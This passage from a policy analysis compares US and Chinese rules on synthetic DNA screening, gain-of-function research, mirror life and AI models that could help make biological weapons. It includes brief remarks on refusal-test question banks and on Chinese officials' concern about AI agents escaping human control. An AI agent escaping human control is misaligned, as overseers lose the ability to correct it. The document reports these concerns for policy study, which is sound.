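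Article 39 is the nearest thing to a legal basis for screening. It requires the state to keep certain important equipment and "special biological agents" traceable. Buyers must register purchases of items on the control list and report them to the authorities, and individuals may not buy or hold listed items at all. The government could create a binding duty without new legislation by listing benchtop synthesizers or particular kinds of synthetic DNA, but no public list under the article appears to include them. Even if they were listed, the duty would fall on the purchaser, and officials would need a further rule to make suppliers check what is in an order.

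The Ministry of Science and Technology could have put a screening duty in the draft regulation on biotechnology research safety that it released for comment in March 2019. The draft does not appear to have been finalized. The Tianjin guidelines don't bind suppliers either.

Some Chinese suppliers screen orders voluntarily. GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing, belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen orders and customers. Companies with many foreign customers have a much stronger commercial reason to join than small suppliers that sell only to Chinese laboratories. There seems to be no official count of Chinese suppliers that screen.

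Chinese specialists have proposed going further. Wang, Sun and Zhang of Tianjin University want a domestic screening system, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association has joined NTI in calling for mandatory screening. These proposals suggest that a Chinese rule would have domestic support, but a government cannot cite them as law.

### How much of the market a duty covers

Wang, Sun and Zhang put the world gene synthesis market at 7.16 billion yuan in the 2023 financial year. China accounted for 0.9 billion yuan of that, or about 12.6%.

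Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the market a binding screening duty will cover once the American policy is fully in force. The estimate also depends on the American share of world spending and federal grantees' share of American spending. No official source appears to publish either number, so the table uses two sets of assumptions, chosen only to show a plausible range. In the lower case, Americans make 40% of the world's purchases, and federal grantees make 30% of American purchases. In the higher case, the shares are 50% and 60%.

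| Customers | Duty to use a screened supplier? | Share of world spending, lower case | Share of world spending, higher case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal grantees | Yes | 12% | 30% |
| Other US customers | No | 28% | 20% |
| Customers in China | None found | 13% | 13% |
| Customers elsewhere | Not counted here | 47% | 37% |

In both cases, American customers outside the federal policy spend more than all customers in China. With a 40% American share, that remains true unless federal grantees account for more than about 69% of American spending. If American negotiators pressed China to close its gap, their own country's gap would therefore be larger, at least by value.

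If both countries made screening mandatory for all their customers, the mandates would cover 53% of world spending in the low case and 63% in the high case. A Chinese mandate alone would add only 13 percentage points, but this figure partly reflects price. If Chinese suppliers charge less per gene, China's share of orders is higher than its share of spending.

The two countries differ somewhat in who has no duty to use a supplier that screens orders. In the United States, biotechnology companies that use their own capital, laboratories that depend on private foundations, and individuals have no such duty. In China, a university laboratory with a state grant appears to be in the same position as a private company, because no published rule requires either to use a supplier that screens.

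These percentages measure legal duties, and actual screening is certainly more common. The gene synthesis consortium has long claimed that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. Much of the remaining capacity probably belongs to small suppliers, so the proportion of companies that screen could be much lower. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

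### Cost, audits and uneven enforcement

The usual argument for a mandate is that screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling but the cost of screening is more or less fixed, because a highly paid employee still has to investigate any order that comes close to a match. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of the price.

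In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. The United States has now adopted this idea, but a supplier with no federally funded customers gains no commercial advantage by complying. NTI says a rule tied to funding can narrow the gap between careful and careless suppliers but can't close it. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove the advantage of not screening, which helps explain why large American manufacturers support such a mandate.

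A mandate would still cost small suppliers more per order, because they have fewer orders over which to spread the cost. Free software could reduce that cost. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents one such tool, the Common Mechanism, as a way to address the cost of developing screening tools and their uneven adoption between countries. But suppliers would still have to pay an employee to follow up flagged orders, so a government that wanted small suppliers to comply might have to subsidise a shared review service.

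Auditing is a more serious worry. If suppliers could satisfy a mandate by posting a statement on a website, it would mostly reward those willing to post one. The new US policy relies on NIST to address this, but the agency's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told Science that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. Esvelt also expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. If NIST cannot verify enough screening tools by October 2027, the government will have to delay the requirement or leave grantees with few suppliers of synthetic DNA.

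In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) recommends expanding the American industry of third-party screening companies, which could relieve suppliers of some of the work. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. That risk seems real here, because the firms with the best screening tools are the natural advisers on what the standard should require.

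Auditing also creates a problem for matching declarations, because each government would want evidence that the other's suppliers screen orders. Sentinel Bio's strategy includes making it hard for a malicious customer to tell which suppliers might let an order through, and publishing each company's test results would reveal this. The two governments could instead publish totals, such as the number of suppliers they had tested and the number they had penalised, and keep individual results confidential. The totals would provide less evidence than an arms inspector would want, but much more than either government publishes now.

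Both sides have reason to fear uneven enforcement. American suppliers could lose business if China adopted the same rules but didn't enforce them. Chinese suppliers could suspect that Washington would use certification to keep them out of the American market, however good their screening was. Hopkins sees market access as a strength of the American approach, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would adopt screening without any diplomacy. Beijing could see this as the spread of American rules that the Tianjin paper opposes.

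An international standard would be easier for both governments to accept. Both countries' national standards bodies belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which in 2024 published ISO 20688-2, a standard on the production of synthetic genes that includes provisions on biosecurity screening. An ISO standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it, but either government could refer to this one without adopting the other's list. Hopkins recommends that American rules align with ISO standards and build on the benchmarks that NIST is developing. China could test its tools against the same standard in its own laboratories.

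Gronvall's broader reservation is that screening is only one safeguard among many. She told Science that the government should also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural outbreaks too. Her point is a good reason not to present screening as a complete defence, but not an argument against a mandate, since the two hardly compete for money.

### A shared duty for publicly funded research

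| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life sciences funding; suppliers only if they want to sell to them | No one, as far as published rules show |
| What conduct the rule covers | Buying synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines; suppliers screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more | No specific duty to screen |
| What happens on breach | Loss of funds, ineligibility, possible fraud claims | Nothing for failing to screen; prosecution for knowingly helping to make a weapon |
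| What an outsider can see | The policy, and in time NIST's standards | Voluntary statements by some companies |

Based on these answers, a statement that both countries require synthesis screening would be false for China and misleading about the United States. A statement that both encourage screening would be safer, but it would give nobody a reason to change anything, and the drafters would still have to find an official Chinese document that encourages it.

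China could match the US rule fairly quickly by copying the American method. Its science ministry and National Natural Science Foundation could require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, without a new law from the NPC Standing Committee. Each government could then declare that it requires the researchers it funds to use such suppliers and will continue to do so. If public grants paid for half of Chinese purchases, the Chinese condition would cover about 6% of the world market. Although this share is small, the declaration would be true and would commit China to a duty that its suppliers do not have today.

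## Oversight of high-risk pathogen research

Separate rules determine which experiments a laboratory may do once it has lawfully obtained a pathogen or the DNA to build part of one. The United States refuses to fund experiments whose results it considers too dangerous. China requires licenses for laboratories and approval for work with dangerous pathogens, regardless of who funds it, but it has not published the list that was supposed to define high-risk research. A declaration that both governments "oversee high-risk research" would be accurate only if the two approaches cover roughly the same experiments.

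### The American policy of July 2026

The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. It carries out the May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research and replaces a 2024 policy.

The 2024 policy relied on lists of agents and types of experiment. According to COGR, an association of research universities, it "vastly" expanded the number of agents and types of experiment that needed review. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the President ordered its replacement the day before. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that the policy still let funding agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decide which experiments deserved the toughest scrutiny.

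The new policy drops the lists and covers any biological agent or toxin that can cause harm. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent's effects become more harmful.
2. A useful immune response or a vaccine stops working as well against it.
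3. The agent resists treatment or prevention, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
5. It can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or large trade losses in agriculture. This excludes plenty of ordinary laboratory work that meets the first condition. A harmless virus that has adapted to growing in mouse cells, for example, has technically changed its host range.

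| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| Any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
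| Other research abroad that could threaten health, safety, the economy or national security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

The line between the first two categories depends on likelihood. Research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and is prohibited if there is a "substantial risk". The policy does not define "substantial". The American Society for Microbiology called the distinction ambiguous. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, quotes the society's statement and replies that the seven categories cover the same ground as the Fink Report, a 2004 American study of dual-use biology. That shows the categories aren't new, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some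 scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

Other critics are more concerned about the research the policy might stop than about its wording. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts said that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does allow the development of vaccines and other countermeasures, and reviewers are supposed to weigh that benefit against the risks. How much this helps will depend on the reviewers' first few decisions.

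The policy regulates computer-based research much more lightly. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and even to design new agents on a computer, unless an entity of concern is involved. The prohibition and the review requirement apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasted this monitoring with a funding ban. The policy therefore contains no rule on AI-assisted design as such that the United States could cite in a declaration.

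### Who decides, and what a breach costs

Before applying for funding, a project's lead scientist, called the principal investigator, must state in writing whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, the investigator and an institutional review committee of at least five qualified members write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

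If a funding agency is seriously considering the project, the institution prepares a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. According to Mondaq, the plan cannot be used to get permission for prohibited work.

The assessment then goes to a single federal panel, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and biodefence. The panel should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which an investigator declared that the rules did not apply, and it must publish an annual report.

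The panel is only partly independent. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations, so the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the decision. Reason argued in 2025 that oversight outside the funding department would need an act of Congress. Members of Congress introduced two bills for an independent board that March, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

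After a project is approved, the institution's committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

An investigator who fails to recognise or report such research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, as it does for DNA synthesis, so a knowingly false declaration could lead to a fraud case.

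### What was in place by December 2026

The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review panel and 17 November for agency guidance and a list of entities of concern. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance, which it requires within 120 days in one section and within 180 days in another.

Little of this seems to have happened on time. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* stated that all projects identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would remain paused until NIH set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still described the pause as in force and the guidance as pending. By then, NIH had issued guidance on the DNA synthesis policy, which was less than a month old. No agency appears to have announced the panel's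 members or published the list of entities of concern.

NIH introduced the suspension in June 2025, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, under a shorter definition that covered making an agent more pathogenic or more transmissible. The executive order's suspension of funding stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. An American official could therefore truthfully declare in December that the government does not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, but not yet that an independent panel reviews the borderline cases.

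### China's three tiers and the missing list

In Chapter 4 of China's Biosecurity Law, Article 34 prohibits biotechnology research, development and application that endangers public health or damages biological resources and ecosystems. Article 36 divides research into high, medium and low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment.

Article 38 allows only organisations with legal personality, established in China, to do high-risk and medium-risk research. This excludes scientists working independently and foreign companies without a Chinese entity. Eligible organisations must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities, assess the risks, and prepare control and emergency plans.

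The law does not define the risk tiers, which weakens it. Article 36 requires the science, health and agriculture authorities to publish the classification standards and a list of activities, but six years after the law's adoption, no such list appears to be public. Research institutions must still judge the risk of their own work under Article 37, without an official list to check. It is also unclear which office would approve a high-risk project that falls outside the laboratory rules.

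Older documents fill only part of the gap. The science ministry's 2017 measures also sorted research into three tiers, but they predate the law and leave most of the responsibility to institutions. The ministry's unfinished 2019 draft regulation would have provided a fuller system. The more recent rules deal with other matters. A revised Infectious Diseases Law took effect in September 2025, and a State Council regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies followed in May 2026. The regulation covers trials in people, not experiments on pathogens.

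China's penalties depend heavily on the type of violation. For research that the state prohibits, Article 74 of the Biosecurity Law provides for fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if the profits were large. Those responsible can be banned from the field for ten years to life. But an institution that runs a pathogen experiment without the required approval, or in a laboratory of too low a grade, faces only a warning and an order to stop and hand over or destroy the samples, unless serious harm results. A large American university could lose far more for breaking the US federal policy. Chinese inspectors do have strong powers to find violations, since Article 25 allows them to enter premises, copy records, and seal sites or seize equipment.

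### Laboratory permits and ethics review

China's laboratory rules are older and much more specific than the Biosecurity Law. The State Council issued its regulation on pathogen laboratories in 2004, after the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory that spring, and has amended it several times. Chapter 5 of the Biosecurity Law builds on the same system.

The regulation grades laboratories from 1 to 4, with level 4 the most secure. Laboratories at levels 1 and 2 register with local authorities and may not work with highly pathogenic microbes, unless the pathogen catalogue allows a particular task at a lower level. Level 3 and 4 laboratories need central government approval before construction and national accreditation before they open. Individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory or do pathogen experiments.

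In China, Level 3 and 4 laboratories need approval from provincial or national authorities, in addition to their laboratory permit, for particular experiments with highly pathogenic microbes. Only national authorities can approve experiments with microbes that China has never found on its territory or has declared eradicated. At least two people must be present during work with highly pathogenic microbes, and the laboratory must keep its records for 20 years.

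Chinese measures that took effect in December 2023 add a stage of ethics review. Institutions must review research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment or public order. For a short list of sensitive activities, outside experts must then re-examine the institution's decision. The first item is the synthesis of new species that could have a major effect on human health, values or the environment, but the list does not mention gain-of-function research by name.

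### One project in both systems

Suppose a university laboratory wants to modify a virus that both countries treat as highly pathogenic, in order to understand how it causes disease. Experts see a real but not large chance that the modified virus could infect new hosts.

| | United States, with federal money | China, whoever pays |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The investigator declares that the work is potential dangerous gain-of-function research | The institution judges the risk for itself, and its biosafety and ethics committees review the plan |
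| Outside review | The federal panel reviews the full assessment, normally within 90 days | A national expert committee reviews work that might create a highly pathogenic agent |
| Final decision | The funding agency | The provincial or national health authority, which normally has 15 days |
| Main criterion | Whether the experiment could have a prohibited outcome, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Whether the laboratory, its staff and its precautions are adequate for the pathogen |
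| If the risk turns out to be greater | The investigator stops and reports within 24 hours | The institution reassesses the risk and may need a new approval |

The most important difference is that US reviewers have to decide whether an experiment should be done with public money at all, while Chinese officials mostly decide whether a particular laboratory can do it safely. US federal funding is ruled out at the first step if an experiment is intended to give a virus new hosts and the result could do serious harm. The Chinese rules have no matching category, although they contain one narrow ban, on combining the complete genomes of two different pathogens. The general prohibition in Article 34 would also allow officials to refuse a project they thought too dangerous, but there is no published standard for when they should.

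China could not honestly match a statement such as "we prohibit dangerous gain-of-function research", but both governments could come much closer to saying that they require official review before researchers they fund do work that could make a highly pathogenic agent more dangerous. That would be true of China now, through its experiment approvals and expert committee, and would become true of the United States once the panel is working.

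### Private money, military work and what outsiders can see

The American prohibition applies to federally funded research, not privately funded research. However, a university that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research, including work that a company or foundation pays for. Every year, it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to its main federal funder.

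A company that receives no federal money is only strongly encouraged to adopt similar procedures and warned that ignoring them may affect its chances of federal funding later. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The bills GAO described would not have closed this gap, because they too concerned federal funding.

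China's law formally covers everyone, and a private company needs the same permits and approvals as a state university. Limiting a declaration to research that each government funds would therefore understate what the law covers. The gap in China's law is that no list specifies what its broadest category includes.

Military research is harder to compare. The American policy applies to government laboratories and to every federal agency that conducts or funds life sciences research, with no stated exemption for defence or classified work. Urgent national security projects can get a faster review, but this applies to potential cases and does not lift the prohibition. The panel's public reports will leave out information that could harm national security, so outsiders are unlikely to learn how the panel has treated a classified project.

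Under China's laboratory regulation, the armed forces' own health authority supervises military laboratories "with reference to" the civilian rules. That phrase usually lets Chinese authorities adapt a rule instead of applying it exactly. The Central Military Commission's science and technology body was among the ten organisations that issued the 2023 ethics measures, which suggests that the armed forces accept the principle of ethics review, but a foreign government cannot learn from this what they have approved. Neither country's research rules would provide a basis for a declaration about military laboratories.

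Outsiders can see more of the American system than the Chinese one in civilian research too. Institutions that follow NIH's biosafety guidelines must post the minutes of their biosafety committees online, and anyone can request accident reports under freedom of information law. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetically modified material to natural pathogens and other hazards. The draft would require institutions to report every incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory. The comment period closed in October, and NIH had not finished the policy by late November. Chinese laboratories must report leaks and thefts of highly pathogenic microbes to the authorities within hours, but the authorities do not routinely publish these reports or their approvals of individual experiments.

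### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and natural DNA has "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread widely through people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

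The American policy covers mirror organisms in one footnote, which adds their creation to the first of the seven outcomes. Wain-Hobson welcomed this because it brought together two debates: European scientists had discussed mirror life seriously but said little about gain-of-function research. But the policy does not define a mirror organism, and the prohibition, as elsewhere in the policy, applies only to federal funding.

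China does not appear to have published an official position on mirror life. The closest rule requires a second ethics review of research on synthesising new species. Creating a mirror bacterium would almost certainly require this review, but reviewers could still approve the work. Article 34 might also apply, if officials accepted that the research endangered public health.

A narrow matching commitment on mirror life still looks more achievable than one on gain-of-function research in general. No laboratory is known to be close to making a mirror organism, so neither government would have to end an existing programme, and scientists would have fewer borderline cases to argue about. However, China has a strong interest in the chemistry. Ting Zhu's group at Westlake University in Hangzhou has made large mirror-image enzymes, and mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body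 breaks them down slowly. A declaration would therefore have to cover only mirror organisms that can reproduce and exclude mirror-image molecules.

China would first need a domestic rule on mirror life that it could declare. The simplest would be a condition on state research grants, which would match the American prohibition almost exactly. Without such a rule, a Chinese statement on mirror life would be a new political promise rather than a restatement of domestic law.

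### The ban on funding research in China

The American policy also bars federal agencies from funding life sciences research of any kind in a country of concern, which is awkward for any joint message with Beijing. The policy does not name the countries, but the executive order behind it gave China as an example. The ban applies regardless of how dangerous the work is, so it would cover a study of diabetes as well as one of influenza. Research in other countries can qualify for funding if the agency is satisfied with the safeguards, but a country of concern cannot gain an exemption by improving its oversight or its laboratories.

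Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should describe their oversight to a government that has decided such oversight makes no difference. The ban also removes a natural way for each side to learn how the other's rules work, since American agencies will lose the view of Chinese laboratories they had as funders.

These diplomatic difficulties are real, but they don't make the declarations contradictory. The funding ban governs where American money goes, while the declarations would describe what each government requires at home. China is also becoming more restrictive. A draft published by two of its ministries on 16 October would ban exports of specified technology for genetically modifying pathogens and for directed gain-of-function work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Six days later, the US Treasury proposed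 barring Americans from certain investments in Chinese biotechnology, as Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) reported. Declarations about domestic oversight would not conflict with the measures on either side, although declarations promising joint research would.

The United States also used the policy's press release to invite other countries to help end dangerous gain-of-function research. China could respond to that invitation without endorsing the funding ban, provided the American declaration cited only the policy's gain-of-function provisions. The overdue list of entities of concern will probably name China or Chinese institutions, so publishing it in the same week as the declarations would give Beijing a good reason to withhold its own declaration.

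## Rules on AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon

American research policy lets scientists use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, and China's laboratory permits cover work with physical microbes. A duty to stop an AI model from helping someone plan a biological weapon would therefore have to come from rules on AI. China has binding rules on public AI services, but they do not mention biological weapons. The US government mentions these weapons in its plans and its testing of models, but no federal law requires AI developers to guard against such misuse. California has the most specific binding rule in either country.

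### China's binding rules on AI services

China's main binding rules are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to the public there. Providers must not generate content that Chinese laws and administrative regulations prohibit, such as content that promotes terrorism or endangers national security. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off users who use the service for illegal activity.

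The general wording could cover biological weapons, although they are not among the examples. Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law prohibits helping others to obtain a biological weapon, so a regulator could argue that instructions for making one are prohibited content. No published enforcement case appears to test this argument.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. If a service breaks the rules, officials can order corrections, suspend it or impose penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

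The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*). A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and improving the monitoring of AI risks, but it places no specific duty on developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. According to Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, often summons a company for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem. This may work well as regulation, but foreign governments can observe little of it.

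China has no general AI statute yet. A spokesman for its economic planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that the government would speed up work on an AI Law, according to the trade bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

### What the national standards test

The measures leave the content of the security assessment to technical documents, most of which come from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. In its February 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, TC260 told providers to watch for the use of AI to "create biological or chemical weapons". The document mattered more than its rank suggests because it set out how to carry out the assessment that the binding measures require, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

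That reference came with no detailed requirements, and the draft national standard that followed left it out, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* noted. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, none of which is biological weapons. The nearest are promoting terrorism, endangering national security, endangering someone's health, and a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits.

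The standard has precise numbers for the risks it does list:

- A provider must not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".
- At least 90% of the model's sampled output must contain none of the 31 risks.
- The bank of questions that testers use must have at least 2,000 entries, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the others.
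- A second bank, of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, has to cover only those 17 risks.

These tests would be a poor check on a model's answers about weapons even if the authorities added the subject. Fifty questions on biological weapons would make up 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could fail every one of them and still pass the 90% test. An overall average makes sense for offensive or inaccurate text, where each failure usually does limited harm, but one detailed answer about a weapon could do more harm than many offensive ones. ChinaTalk concluded that the standard's main priority is political censorship.

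The standard, GB/T 45654, is only recommended, but a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published an English translation, thinks it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

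A companion standard covers training data, where one might expect a rule on weapons knowledge. CSET translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, but had not found a public copy of the final text at the time.

China's first mandatory standard in this area will probably concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standards authorities approved the project in July 2026. Chinese officials are mainly worried about agents escaping human control, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, but the standard's drafters could also require tests of whether agents help people make weapons.

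### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese document that deals most directly with biological weapons. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024 under the CAC's direction. China's computer emergency response centre, another body under the CAC, organised the drafting of version 2.0 a year later. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the contributors included leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The Framework does not bind these contributors, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

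Versions 1.0 and 2.0 treat biological weapons differently:

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| How the model would help | It reduces the ability a person needs to design, make, acquire and use a weapon | Its training data may include basic weapons knowledge, and some systems can also look things up |
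| Name of the risk | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
| Main advice | Keep sensitive data out of training; trace what users do with the system; remove features open to abuse | Keep sensitive data out of training |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) advises developers, in a single sentence, to choose their training data carefully and leave out sensitive material on missiles and weapons of mass destruction. It does not specify which data are sensitive or who decides. Virology textbooks and thousands of ordinary research papers contain information that a weapon-maker could use, so a developer could follow this advice by removing a handful of documents or most of the microbiology literature.

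Version 2.0 explains the danger more fully. It acknowledges that large training sets may contain basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some models use retrieval tools, which find outside documents and feed them to the model. It warns that extremists or terrorists could exploit such systems "to acquire relevant know-how" and even to make and use weapons, as translated by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. But the main remedy is still to exclude sensitive data from training, which does nothing about documents that the model retrieves later.

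TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface focuses on automated cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and does not mention biology. The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Since the CAC now appears to oversee a new edition every September, a declaration quoting one version's wording on biological weapons could be out of date within a year.

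Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. Some evidence supports this. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. But the national standard issued seven months after version 1.0 leaves biological weapons out of its list of risks, although the 2024 document for providers had mentioned them.

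Chinese officials acknowledge fairly openly that practice falls short of the official advice. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, said at the launch of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### What the US government has asked developers to do

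The short biosecurity section of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan acknowledges that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Apart from its recommendations on DNA suppliers, the section calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with security agencies and research institutions to build and update tests of national security risks. This instruction is for government offices and does not bind developers.

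CAISI, part of NIST, tests models for dangerous capabilities, including in biology. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers for early access and cannot demand a model or block its release. Developers have had no federal duty to report their own test results since Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added more voluntary measures. It told agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified process for benchmarking them, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy. But the framework is for assessing cyber capabilities, according to *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) by CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Three days later Trump replaced a 2024 national security memorandum that had told CAISI's predecessor to test models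 for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. CAISI can still run such tests, but it now has less formal instruction to do so.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that leaves it will face no penalty beyond embarrassment. An American declaration could mention the accord as a promise by the companies, but not as a requirement of US law.

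### State laws, and the federal effort to override them

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. Both states' laws apply to developers of very large models, defined by the number of calculations used to train them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ training calculations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, after amendments |
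| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks. These explicitly include a model giving expert-level help to someone who makes or releases a biological weapon, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form. That exclusion is sensible, since a developer can't remove published information from circulation, but whether it applies to a model that gathers scattered public facts into something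 more useful could be disputed.

California requires each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, publish that decision in a framework, and follow it. The state does not require a model to refuse anything. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply fully, although journalists and competitors can at least read the framework.

Illinois legislators have taken up similar rules, and the White House wants to stop this kind of law from spreading. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks described it as a response to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (Yao and Lin 2026, *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). He said the administration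 would work with Congress to turn the framework's principles into legislation. Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the states, and an executive order cannot repeal California's SB 53. But if a president cited SB 53 to Beijing, he would be relying on the kind of law his own administration is trying to remove.

### What companies have promised

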